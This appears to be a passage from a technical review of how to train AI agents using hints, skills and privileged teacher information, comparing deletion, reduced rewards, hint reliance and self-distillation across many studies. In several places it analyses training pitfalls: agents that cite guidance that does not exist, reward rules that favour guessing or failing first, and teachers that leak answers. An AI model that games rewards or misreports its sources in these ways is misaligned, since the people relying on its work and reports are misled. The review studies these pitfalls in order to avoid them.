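Later reinforcement learning did not reliably stop models from citing missing guidance. After 60 GRPO updates without the skill, models trained on uncorrected records still did so 69% to 86% as often as before. The reward depends on success, so citing instructions that don't exist doesn't lower it.

### Keeping the instructions during training

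The usual argument for deleting hints is that it forces the agent to learn the behaviour itself. *FailForge* (2026), which trains coding agents, deletes the skill so that the student has to store the procedure in its weights instead of copying a visible hint. *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a direct comparison.

The Skill-FT method starts by having a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, attempt tasks with written skills in its prompt. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B then train on 512 of the resulting attempts. The researchers trained one version of each model with the skills still in the context and another with them deleted. Both versions were trained to write the same text, and neither had the skills at test time. For both models, keeping the skills during training gave scores 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points higher than deleting them on all three benchmarks,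 which covered command-line work, web research and building software from documentation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that the skill shows the student when an action is appropriate. In one example, the rule is that a script needs execute permission only if the agent runs it directly. The strong model runs the script through an interpreter, so it leaves the permission unchanged. Seeing the rule lets the student connect this decision to how the script is run, when it might otherwise see only that the permission didn't change.

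Other researchers have found that deletion works better:

| Study | Who made the attempts | Result at test time, without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Sun and colleagues | A stronger model | Keeping better by 2.15 to 4.01 points |
| Liu, He and colleagues | The same model, before training | Deletion better by 3.8 to 8.0 points |
| Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore* | Agents working for real users | Deletion better in a language model's judgment |

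The first two studies each made six comparisons, testing two models on three benchmarks, and the model sizes were the same in both studies. Keeping the hints worked better than deleting them in all six comparisons in one study and worse in all six in the other, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

One possible explanation is which model made the attempts. A model that trains on its own attempts, in the same context in which it made them, already produces each token about as often as it appears in the data. The average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid c)$ over the model's own outputs in context $c$ is zero, so the model learns only because the researchers keep the successes and discard the failures. Deleting the skill from the context also trains the model to act without help as it did with help. A stronger model's attempts differ from the student's habits whether or not the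 skill is there, so keeping the skill reduces what the student can learn by less. This would fit both results, but a proper test would repeat the comparison of Liu, He and colleagues with attempts by a stronger model.

The mixture of training examples may also matter. Chen, Sun and colleagues allowed some attempts made without skills into their training set, so their students may have practised acting both with and without instructions. Alakuijala and colleagues tested a mixture directly in their first round of training. Deleting each section of the hints 90% of the time gave 91.8% on ToolQA and 82.8% on OfficeBench, compared with 91.3% and 79.4% when they deleted all of them, but these differences are within the margin of error. Deleting only half the sections gave a clearly worse 86.4% on ToolQA, so the result supports keeping at most a few hints.

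In *SkillCore*, the agent had to call a tool to load a skill, so training on records that kept the skill also taught the agent to ask for one. After this training, Qwen3-8B tried to load a skill in 44.5% of test tasks, compared with 16.7% before it and 2.6% after training with the skills deleted. These calls were wasted because the skill's text was unavailable in the test. An agent that can ask its teacher for a hint might pick up the same habit. In Skill-FT, the agent didn't have to ask for skills because they were part of the prompt.

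The Skill-FT comparison may also be biased towards keeping the skills. Its system ran up to five rounds of training with the skills kept and chose the final model by its scores on the same benchmarks. The best round beat the first by 2.2 to 4.9 points, and some of that gain was probably luck. If the scores for keeping the skills come from the chosen models, they include that luck. The advantage over deleting the skills is no larger than the gain between rounds.

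All three comparisons used general instructions rather than corrections in the middle of an attempt. Keeping corrections in the training data might do more harm, because the agent would repeatedly see its mistakes followed by messages that correct them, and no such messages will arrive when it works alone. Researchers could test this by training three copies of the agent on the same hinted attempts: one with the hints kept, one with the hints deleted and the sentences that cite them masked, and one with the guidance rewritten as the agent's own steps. They could then compare how often each copy succeeds alone.

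## Rewarding the agent for needing less help

Deleting or rewriting a hint changes what the agent reads during training, but the agent's reward also matters. If success with a hint earns as much as success without one, the reward does little to train the agent to work without hints.

Suppose the teacher gives a hint whenever the agent's first answer is wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent succeeds alone, $q$ the chance that it succeeds after a hint, and $w$ the reward for a hinted success, where an unaided success earns 1. The expected reward is

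$$p + (1-p)\,q\,w$$

Raising $p$ by one percentage point therefore raises the expected reward by only $1-qw$ points. With full reward ($w=1$), the increase is a fifth of a point if hints work 80% of the time, and the agent gains nothing by getting better at solving tasks without hints if they always work.

In the invoice task, an agent that checks totals carefully might succeed alone 40% of the time, and one that names the largest invoice straight away might do so 2% of the time. If hints still lead to success 80% of the time and a success after a hint earns full reward, their expected rewards are 0.88 and 0.80. If training also subtracts 0.01 for each turn, the quick guess becomes the better choice once careful checking takes eight extra turns. If a success after a hint earns only $w=0.4$, the expected rewards before the turn penalty are 0.59 and 0.33, and careful checking is still the better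 choice at eight extra turns.

GRPO can reinforce the habit even more directly, because it also applies a successful attempt's advantage to the tokens in which the agent made the mistake that triggered the hint.

Giving full reward for solutions reached with help makes sense if the agent will still have a teacher in use. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trains a student in conversation with a fixed teacher, on problems such as mathematics and code, and gives full reward to any conversation that ends in a valid solution. The aim is a student that uses feedback well, so the training should teach it to rely on feedback.

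### A smaller reward after a hint

In *SocraticPO*, where a small model answers multiple-choice science questions without tools, the student gets guidance only after a wrong answer. A correct answer after guidance earns the average reward of all earlier attempts in the same training batch:

$$r_k = \frac{\text{total reward in rounds } 1 \text{ to } k-1}{\text{number of attempts in rounds } 1 \text{ to } k-1}$$

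For a batch of 100 tasks, this could work out as follows:

1. The student solves 40 tasks alone and earns 1 for each. The average is 40/100, so a success in the second round will earn 0.40.
2. The student gets guidance on the other 60 tasks and solves 30 of them, which adds 30 × 0.40 = 12.
3. The total is now 52 over 160 attempts, so a success in the third round would earn 0.325.

The third round is only an illustration, because the experiments allowed at most one round of guidance.

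Training depends on how far each reward lies above or below the batch average. After two rounds, the differences are:

| Outcome | With full reward | With the *SocraticPO* rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | +0.563 | +0.675 |
| Correct after guidance | +0.563 | +0.075 |
| Wrong | −0.438 | −0.325 |

Under the rule, an unaided success counts nine times as much as a guided one. But a guided success never counts against the student, because its reward cannot fall below the batch average.

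The rule also offers some protection against leaks. If 57 of the 60 second attempts succeeded, each success would score only 0.0075 above the average, so a teacher that gave away nearly every answer would have almost no effect on training. An occasional leak would still affect training, because a correction based on a leaked answer earns as much as an honest one in the same batch.

The reward for a guided success rises as the student improves, which is odd for a rule meant to reduce its reliance on guidance. If the student solves 80 of 100 tasks alone and half of the rest after guidance, a guided success earns 0.80, and an unaided success counts only four times as much.

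The researchers compared the rule with two simpler ones. Training without a teacher gave an average accuracy of 73.9% on the test questions, which the student always answers alone.

| Reward for a correct answer after guidance | Teacher: copy of the student's model | Teacher: Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of earlier attempts | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Always 0.8 | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| Always 1 | 71.9% | 70.6% |

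With full reward, both teachers made the student worse than it would have been without a teacher, and the stronger teacher did more harm. The student learned to use guidance faster early in training, but its unaided accuracy did not keep up.

This probably happened because too much of each update went into improving the student's use of guidance. The student did not learn to fail on purpose, since *SocraticPO* credits each answer separately and a wrong first answer earns nothing even if the second is right. An agent that earns a single reward for its whole attempt would have both problems.

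The average gives each of the four subjects equal weight, although the biology test has only 50 questions. Without biology, the scores with the stronger teacher are 79.0% for the rule, 77.1% for the fixed 0.8 and 75.1% for full reward, compared with 76.6% for training without a teacher. Full reward still does worse than training without a teacher, but the fixed 0.8 no longer does.

It is also unclear whether the reward needs to adapt. The untrained student got 55% of the test questions right, so the rule probably gave guided successes a reward well under 0.8 for much of the training. The researchers did not try a fixed factor below 0.8, and one of 0.5 might have worked just as well.

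### Hints only after every attempt fails

Liao and colleagues avoid the problem by separating unaided attempts from hinted ones. Their model writes itself a hint from the reference solution only after every unaided attempt in a group has failed on a mathematics problem. It writes a stronger hint only if the next group fails too. The failed attempts get no reward when a later attempt succeeds, so training never reinforces failing first.

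This also gradually reduces the hints without a schedule, because the model triggers fewer of them as it improves. During Llama-3.2-3B's training, the number of problems that needed hints fell.

Compared with plain GRPO, self-hinting raised average scores on six mathematics tests by 2.0 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems that Llama never solved during training fell from 40.2% to 30.0%. However, training Qwen2.5-7B took 2.3 times as long, and the researchers did not test plain GRPO with the same extra time.

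A lighter version takes 1.2 times as long as GRPO. It raises a problem's hint level when the success rate in the previous pass was below 35%. Its gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. The hint level never goes down, so a problem that once needed a hint keeps it, and the model may never practise that problem without one.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a rule that also lowers the level. After each group of $K$ unaided attempts, the hint level for that problem rises by one if all of them failed and falls by one if any succeeded. On average the level falls when the unaided success rate exceeds

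$$1 - 2^{-1/K}$$

With eight attempts this is 8.3%, so the help fades out long before the model can solve the problem reliably.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether to keep the hint in the context during the update, using 4,500 problems that the model had never solved in ordinary training. Keeping the hint gave an average score of 59.2%, and deleting it gave 56.5%. Deletion worked better in the fine-tuning experiments of Liu, He and colleagues, even though the model also trained on its own attempts there. One difference is that reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, and deleting the hint changes how likely the model was to write those attempts. Liao and colleagues did not correct for that change, whereas Beacon weights each token by a ratio that accounts for it.

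Other methods reduce the help on a schedule, including several for agents:

- *LANG* (2026), which is about reasoning in several languages without tools, shows the model the beginning of a solution and shortens it along a cosine curve. Half the solution remains at the midpoint, and none at the end.
- *SKILL0* (2026) trains agents with a set of written skills in the context and removes some of them at each stage until none are left.
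- *Harness Annealing* (2026) starts with software that checks an agent's work, prescribes its workflow and keeps track of the state of the task. Training then adds examples made without the checks, then without the workflow, and finally without the tracking.

*PATS* (2026) instead adjusts an agent's skills according to the results of each group of attempts, and discards them when the agent is deployed. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) keeps most training unaided from the start, with seven ordinary attempts for every two with hints.

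*SKILLC* (2026) objects that gradual withdrawal leaves the policy update itself unchanged. While a skill is in the context, a success that depends on it counts as much as one that doesn't.

### Hint reliance

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* measures this dependence and uses it to train the hint writer. The method, HiLL, works on mathematics problems without tools. When all eight of the student's attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer, a small model, reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The student makes eight new attempts with each hint that passes a check for leaks and format. The attempts made with the best-scoring hint replace the failed ones in the student's update, and all four scores train the hint writer.

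The score uses hint reliance, which is how much likelier the student's successful attempts are with the hint than without it. For an attempt $\tau$ at problem $x$ with hint $h$, it is

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid x, h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid x)$$

To compute it, the system takes an attempt the student wrote with the hint and measures how likely the same student would be to write that attempt without the hint.

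In the invoice task, suppose a hint changes the probability of only one step:

| Hint | Step that changes | Chance without the hint | Chance with it | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An invoice total includes every line, not just the goods." | Adding the delivery charge | 30% | 80% | 1.0 |
| "It is either 37 or 38." | Choosing 37 | 1.6% | 50% | 3.5 |
| "Look at invoice 37." | Choosing 37 | 1.6% | 95% | 4.1 |

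The agent succeeds half the time with the second hint, so the hint looked ideal by the share of mixed groups. But the hint's reliance shows that most of this success came from the hint.

Reliance also sets a lower limit on unaided success. Let $p_h$ be the success rate with the hint, $p$ the rate without it, and $\bar\rho$ the average reliance of the correct hinted attempts. The probability of a particular correct attempt is the probability of succeeding times the probability of that attempt among the successes. Splitting both terms of the reliance this way and averaging gives

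$$\bar\rho = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\tau \mid x, h, \text{correct})\,\|\,P(\tau \mid x, \text{correct})\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the hint changes the way the student succeeds. It is never negative, so $\bar\rho \ge \log(p_h/p)$, and therefore

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\bar\rho}$$

If the student succeeds 60% of the time with a hint, a reliance of 0.5 guarantees an unaided success rate of at least 36%, and a reliance of 3 guarantees only 3%.

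The student may succeed far more often than the guaranteed 3%. The hint may have led it to a method it rarely uses, when it could succeed just as often with its usual one. In that case, the KL term is large, which makes the bound far too low.

The bound also describes the student before the update, so it can't show how much the student will learn. An attempt that is equally likely with and without the hint has zero reliance on the hint, but the student could already have produced that attempt alone.

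If the student almost never solves a problem, a very helpful hint can't have low reliance. For example, a hint that raises the success rate from 2% to 60% has a reliance of at least log 30, or about 3.4. HiLL writes hints only after the student fails eight times in a row, which would happen less than 3% of the time if the unaided success rate were 36%. In practice, its hint writer has to trade some immediate success for lower reliance.

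A valid hint earns the score

$$\big(1 - p_h^8 - (1-p_h)^8\big)\, e^{-\hat\rho/0.3}$$

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. In the second, $\hat\rho$ is the average reliance per token, with negative values counted as zero. A hint that fails the check gets −0.2.

Averaging over tokens lets the system compare attempts of different lengths, but the bound applies only to the total. An average of 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 50, and at that total the bound guarantees practically nothing.

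The following table gives average scores without hints on six mathematics tests and on two tests of other subjects. Scaf-GRPO used hints from GPT-5.2.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B: other subjects | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| Self-hinting | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
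| HiLL, ignoring reliance | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

Taking reliance into account added 0.9 and 1.5 points in mathematics, and slightly more for Qwen in other subjects. When the score ignored reliance, reliance rose steadily during training. Each HiLL training step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, so part of HiLL's advantage may come from the extra computation.

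When Liao and colleagues ran Scaf-GRPO and plain GRPO as baselines, Scaf-GRPO did no better in mathematics, although it did better in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. Liao and colleagues suggest that the hints from GPT-5.2 may have revealed too much.

The teacher trained for low reliance wrote shorter hints with less mathematics. For a problem about the path of a moving intersection point, HiLL's 18-word hint suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The version trained without regard to reliance wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations. The student succeeded in 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one.

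Low reliance does not rule out leaks. In another of the published examples, the student must find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. HiLL's hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and "a result just above 25". The shorter diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint nearly states the answer. The researchers present this hint as conceptual guidance, and their leak check evidently did not reject it.

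Averaging over tokens may be part of the reason. An answer is only a few tokens, so a hint can determine the answer without changing much else in a long solution. In the invoice task, if an attempt has 1,000 tokens and the hint "It is either 37 or 38" changes only the choice of invoice, the average reliance is 0.0035, which lowers the hint's score by about 1%. A builder using this method for agents should therefore also look at the steps where reliance is highest, and still check each hint for leaks.

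### Rewarding the teacher for later results

A teacher's reward can also depend on how the student does after the lesson. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SHERPA*, trained Qwen3-8B to teach mathematics problems, without tools, to a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each lesson has three stages:

1. The teacher solves the problem privately.
2. It tutors the student for up to ten turns. A judge model blocks any message that reveals the final answer, but lets partial solutions through.
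3. The student attempts the same problem eight times with the conversation in its context and eight times without it. The teacher's reward is the difference between the two success rates.

The students also differed in the teaching they accepted. One wanted each step justified, for instance, and another wanted the problem divided into smaller goals. If a message didn't fit, the student received nothing and the teacher got a complaint. Xu and colleagues trained the teacher on four types of student and tested it on seven:

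| Teacher | Students' success rate after the lesson |
|---|---|
| No lesson | 36% |
| Untrained | 48.6% |
| Trained only on a student with no preference | 52.0% |
| Trained on four types of student | 69.0% |

Part of the improvement came from learning to satisfy each student's preference. But for the student with no preference, the success rate also rose, from 53.2% with the untrained teacher to 76.2% with the fully trained one. The share of acceptable messages stayed at about 83%, so the acceptable messages must have become more helpful, more numerous, or both.

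These results measure success with help, because the student still has the lesson in its context. Its weights never change, so without the conversation it would score 36% again, whatever the teacher had done. The unaided success rate is therefore fixed for a given problem and student, and subtracting it does not change which lessons earn the most. A teacher can earn a high reward by working through everything except the final step.

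Rewarding a teacher for the student's unaided performance would require training the student on the lesson and then testing it with an empty context, ideally on a related problem. Each reward would take far more compute, and a single lesson might change the student too little to measure.

*The Assistance Dilemma* also trains a teacher with a student whose weights stay fixed, but it discourages long messages. Messages of up to 150 tokens carry no length penalty. If all the messages run to 300 tokens, the teacher gets half the reward for any improvement, and at 450 tokens it gets a fifth. If a lesson makes the student worse, the teacher gets the full negative reward regardless of length. This could discourage a teacher from writing out whole solutions, but a message that gives away the answer, such as "Look at invoice 37", can be short enough to avoid the length penalty.

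Penalizing the teacher can make it teach worse. Xu and colleagues penalized their teacher by 0.25 or 0.5 when a message revealed the answer or didn't suit the student. Its average score for teaching quality on a separate benchmark fell from 79.2% to 70.6% with the smaller penalty and 66.0% with the larger one. Because the penalties covered both faults, the experiment doesn't show what a penalty for leaks alone would do.

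### Faster learning, but narrower transfer

An agent can succeed on its training tasks without hints and still have learned little that is useful elsewhere. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems and tested how far the skill transferred. Only the grader ran the model's programs.

They compared plain GRPO with two versions that added a hint to the training problem, either pseudocode (an outline of the program) or the key idea. The tests ranged from the training problems themselves to unrelated ones:

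| Training | Steps | Training problems | Same problems in C++ | Same problems, new story | Same kind of problem | Unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| GRPO | 60 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 24% | 29% |
| GRPO | 120 | 51% | 46% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| GRPO | 170 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Pseudocode hints | 70 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 23% | 27% |
| Key-idea hints | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |
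| Key-idea hints | 110 | 70% | 63% | 42% | 21% | 30% |

With hints, the model reached 60% on the training problems in 60 to 70 steps, compared with 170 without them. At 60%, it did about as well as the GRPO model on the same problems in C++ or with a new story, but 10 to 11 points worse on new problems of the same kind and 6 to 8 points worse on unrelated ones. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that hints make successes easier to find but tie what the model learns to the hinted problem.

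However, this comparison matches models by their scores on the training problems, and the GRPO model had trained more than twice as long as the hinted models. At similar numbers of steps, the gap on unrelated problems disappears, with GRPO and key-idea hints both at 29% after 60 steps and both at 30% after 110 to 120. On problems of the same kind, GRPO rose from 24% to 33% between steps 60 and 120, while the model with key-idea hints was still at 21% after 110 steps. Each test has only 64 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but this 12-point gap is harder to dismiss.

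Self-hinting and HiLL seem to show the opposite, since both trained models only on mathematics problems and improved their scores in other subjects. Those models trained on 15,000 problems, so they had less chance to memorise each one, and they got hints on a problem only after every attempt at it had failed. Both papers also compared the best checkpoint of each method from up to 500 steps, rather than checkpoints with matching scores on the training problems. The studies are therefore compatible. Hints can speed up learning without much loss elsewhere if the training problems are varied, but on a small set that the model sees repeatedly, they may mainly help it memorise.

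All the evidence for reduced rewards, low-reliance hints and self-hinting comes from models without tools. Studies of agents mostly withdraw help instead, as SEAL does before the test. SEAL did not vary the reward for succeeding with help.

A builder who applied the *SocraticPO* rule to the invoice agent would have to decide how to reward the turns before a hint. In *SocraticPO*, the verifier marks the first answer wrong before the teacher gives a hint, so the first answer earns nothing. An agent interrupted at turn 3 has not answered yet, and its first two turns may have been sensible. The builder could reward those turns with the agent's success rate when it continues from the same point without the hint.

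## Guiding the agent without showing it a hint

Deleting hints, masking them and giving smaller rewards for hinted successes all address the problem that the agent acted on text it will not have once deployed. Some methods avoid this problem by never showing the agent a hint. A teacher with privileged information can score the words the agent wrote without help, or a teacher can take some of the turns itself. Neither method puts "Look at invoice 37" into the agent's context, but the answer may still shape what the agent learns.

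### Scoring the agent's own words

On-policy distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities on text that the student wrote ("on-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training). The teacher can be a larger model. It can also be a copy of the student with privileged information in its prompt, which is called self-distillation. One round of self-distillation goes like this:

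1. The agent attempts the task alone, with the same prompt that it will have in use.
2. The system gives the teacher the same task and history, plus the privileged information.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the agent's text, and the system records how likely the teacher finds each possible next token at every position.
4. The update moves the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's.

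If $s$ is the agent's context, $I$ the privileged information and $y_i$ the agent's $i$-th token, a common loss is

$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s, I, y_{<i})\big)$$

A version that needs less compute, such as the simplest form of OpenClaw-RL, uses only the token the agent wrote. Either way, every token gets its own signal, so the agent can learn from a single attempt, even a failed one.

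In the version that takes less compute, a token's advantage is the same log ratio that defines hint reliance. Distillation therefore rewards the agent for high reliance, whereas HiLL lowers a hint's score when reliance is high.

In the invoice task, general advice to include every line would therefore give the step of adding the delivery charge an advantage of +1.0. A leaked solution in which the agent opens invoice 37 straight away would give the step of opening it +4.1, a much stronger signal than the useful advice produces.

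The agent can't learn to find the faulty invoice this way, because a different invoice is faulty in the next task. If the teacher in every task goes straight to the faulty invoice, the agent matches the teachers best on average by opening an invoice at random. So hidden scoring can keep the answer out of the agent's context and still teach the agent to guess.

### A demonstration that made the agent worse

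Something like this seems to happen in practice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, compared teachers with different information on WebShop and on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools. They trained on τ-bench's retail tasks and used its airline tasks only for testing. These are the unaided success rates of Qwen3-4B:

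| Training | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Teacher sees a full successful attempt | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher sees the tool's reply to the turn | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| GRPO, no teacher | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| HINT: teacher sees a diagnosis of the turn | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

The successful attempt came from another model, and the teacher was shown all of it at every turn. After training with this teacher, the agent did worse on all three benchmarks than it had without training, and the same happened with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each result comes from a single run, but a drop in all six is unlikely to be chance.

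Liu, Zhang and colleagues think the teacher rewarded the agent for matching the demonstration, whether or not the copied action made sense at that point in the agent's own attempt. For example, the teacher could favour looking up an order that the agent had already looked up.

The paper's own method, HINT, leaves out the demonstration. After each attempt, a copy of the agent receives the full record and the outcome, then writes a short diagnosis of each turn, sometimes with a corrected action. When scoring a turn, the teacher receives that turn's diagnosis, the tool's reply and the outcome, but none of the agent's later turns.

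In one example, the agent should have asked a customer for their name, but it invented one and looked it up. The tool returned a reply that no such user was found. A teacher given only this reply disagrees with the agent mostly about the invented name, while a teacher also given the diagnosis disagrees about the choice of tool. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the disagreement between teacher and agent when the teacher was given the reply, and 37.6% with HINT.

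HINT needs one attempt per task, while GRPO used eight, and training HINT took about half the computing time (4.9 GPU-hours against 9.6). HINT beat GRPO by only 1.7 points on the retail tasks.

One of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses and judged 17% wrong and another 15% empty of useful advice. An agent trained to imitate the corrected actions directly scored only 29.1% on the retail tasks, presumably because it learned to copy the wrong corrections too. In HINT, a wrong diagnosis only distorts the scores for one turn.

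HINT's diagnosing model is never given a reference answer, so it can leak only what the agent came across, but that includes things the agent found after the turn being diagnosed. Suppose the agent opens invoice 52 at turn 2 and finds the error in invoice 37 at turn 9. The diagnosis of turn 2 might be "should have opened 37", which nobody could have known at that point. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found mistakes of this kind among the diagnoses and call them hindsight leakage, but don't report how many they found. A builder could run the guessing test on these diagnoses too, giving the guesser only what the agent had read by that turn.

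### Full solutions that did help

Putting a full solution in the teacher's prompt is not always harmful. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* tested self-distillation on τ-bench and on Travel Planner, where an agent plans trips with tools. The privileged information came from successful attempts by DeepSeek V3.1 and took one of three forms: the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a summary written by the model being trained. For two sizes of Qwen3, the full tool calls worked best in three of four cases and worst in the fourth.

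The difference may lie in the reward. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the teacher, so the agent still receives less reward when copying the teacher leads to failure. The demonstration teacher of Liu, Zhang and colleagues had no such check. The privileged calls also left out the tools' replies, and the starting models were much weaker on τ-bench, so their scores had less room to fall. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

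The same paper's main method, π-Distill, has the privileged copy make the attempts as well. One set of weights plays both parts:

- As the teacher, it attempts the task with the information in view. Its reward is success, minus a penalty for acting in ways that the student would find unlikely.
- As the student, it learns from those attempts without the information. A ratio like Beacon's gives less weight to steps that the student would rarely have taken alone.

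A setting $\alpha$ divides the training between the two parts. At 1 only the teacher trains, at 0 only the student, and since they share weights, each can improve with the other. These are unaided scores for Qwen3-8B, with the best settings found for each method:

| Training | Travel Planner | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
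| Imitating DeepSeek's reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| Self-distillation with a reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |

π-Distill beat imitation followed by reinforcement learning on the first two benchmarks, although it never used DeepSeek's reasoning. That matters because many commercial models show their actions and hide their reasoning. The airline scores come from 50 tasks and varied a good deal between runs.

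Strictly speaking, π-Distill belongs with visible hints, since the model first acts with the information in its prompt and must then act without it. Its results also support the worry about reliance. The further the information moved the teacher's behaviour from the student's at the start, the worse the final score tended to be. That distance is the average hint reliance over all the teacher's attempts. When only the student part was trained, giving the names of the tools without their arguments worked best on τ-bench. With only the names, the agent knows roughly what to do but must work out which order or customer to do it to.

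### Expert traces with the answer cut out

PACT, the method of Du and colleagues, takes more care to keep attempts and solutions apart. For each training task they had a verified record of a successful attempt, mostly by the much larger Qwen3-235B, and removed its final answer. The agent makes its eight attempts without this record, and the verifier's rewards set the advantages as usual. The record then enters the update in two ways:

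1. The system computes how likely the agent's tokens are, before and after the update, with the record in the context. The advantages stay as they were.
2. The agent also learns to write parts of the record. At first this covers the expert's reasoning and tool calls. The reasoning part shrinks to nothing during training, and the weight on tool calls falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

For a random 40% of tasks, the update uses plain reinforcement learning without the record, so that the agent doesn't come to depend on it.

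Qwen3-4B's average score on three tool-use benchmarks rose from 25.9 to 35.8, compared with 32.7 for the best method that did not use the records. Du and colleagues also tried self-distillation with the same records, which averaged 29.2. It raised the ToolHop score from 31.9 to 43.8 but lowered the other two by about a point each, which again suggests that giving full solutions to a scoring teacher can either help or hurt.

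An expert's record can leak the answer even after the final answer is removed. In the invoice task, the record would still show invoice 37's lines and a calculator result of $507.00, next to a printed total of $570.00. A reader could work out the answer from these. The tools' replies were also the most valuable part of the record in Du and colleagues' experiments. Removing them from the context for the first use lowered the score on the FTRL benchmark from 33.2 to 25.9, while removing the reasoning lowered it to 26.1 and removing the tool calls lowered it to 31.1. The replies may help because they show how the environment behaves or because they contain the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

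However, a leak probably does less damage here than in self-distillation, because the verifier alone decides which attempts deserve credit. A record that contains the answer therefore can't make a lucky guess look better than it was. But the agent may still improve mainly at acting when it can see the record. On ToolHop, mixing in a moderate share of plain updates helped, as one would expect if that risk is real.

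### Writing "Hint" without having seen one

Privileged information can leave traces in the output of an agent that never read it. In *ViCuR*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures, mostly in mathematics and without tools. The student was given only the picture and the question, while the teacher's prompt also contained a passage marked "[Hint]". The researchers counted how many of the student's own attempts contained the word "hint", out of about 7,000 in each epoch (one pass through the training data).

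| Student | Teacher | Extra information for the teacher | Attempts with "hint", epoch 1 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Same model | Based on the answer | 107 | 4,054 |
| 2B | Same model | Description of the picture | 88 | 3,264 |
| 2B | 8B model | Description of the picture | 56 | 247 |
| 2B | 8B model | None | 61 | 39 |
| 8B | Same model | Based on the answer | 38 | 3,743 |
| 8B | Same model | Description of the picture | 28 | 2,424 |

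By the fifth epoch, well over half of the small student's attempts mentioned a hint that it had never been shown. The scoring rule explains how this can happen. The student writes "hint" in about 1% of attempts anyway. A teacher with a hint in its prompt assigns the word a much higher probability than the student does, so the word gets a positive advantage and becomes more common, which gives the teacher more chances to reward it.

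This resembles the case of the agents that cited deleted skills, except that those agents' training records came from attempts made with the skill in view. Here the agent made its attempts without seeing a hint, and a builder who searched the first epoch's records for leaks would have found almost none.

Tian and colleagues used descriptions of the picture as a remedy. In a problem about two chords that cross inside a circle, a hint based on the answer named the theorem to use and the products to set equal, while the description only identified which lengths lay on which chord. A student can get that information from the picture, so in principle it can learn to act as the teacher does. The descriptions slowed the spread of the word but didn't stop it. The word stayed rare with a larger teacher, even one that had the same kind of description in its prompt, perhaps because larger models are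 less likely to mention their instructions.

Tian and colleagues support the remedy with a proof. If the description depends only on the picture and the question, it adds no information to them, so the teacher's advice depends on nothing that the student lacks. But the correct answer to a geometry problem also depends only on the picture and the question, so the proof would also apply to a hint that stated the answer. Counting bits has the same weakness in mathematics. The description and the answer differ in how hard it would be for the student to work them out, which the proof doesn't take into account.

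Scoring with answer-based hints also lowered the students' average accuracy on seven tests, from 45.4% to 44.9% for the 2B model and from 60.8% to 58.2% for the 8B model. With descriptions and an extra module to help the student use the picture, the averages were 46.1% and 59.4%. GRPO without a teacher did better than both methods, at 48.5% and 65.4%.

### Letting the teacher take some turns

Another limit of scoring in long tasks is that the attempt continues from a bad turn even when the teacher marks that turn as unlikely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that a larger teacher became less and less certain about the agent's text as an attempt went on. Small errors had led the agent into situations that the teacher would rarely get into, and the teacher's scores were least reliable in those situations,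 where the agent most needed them.

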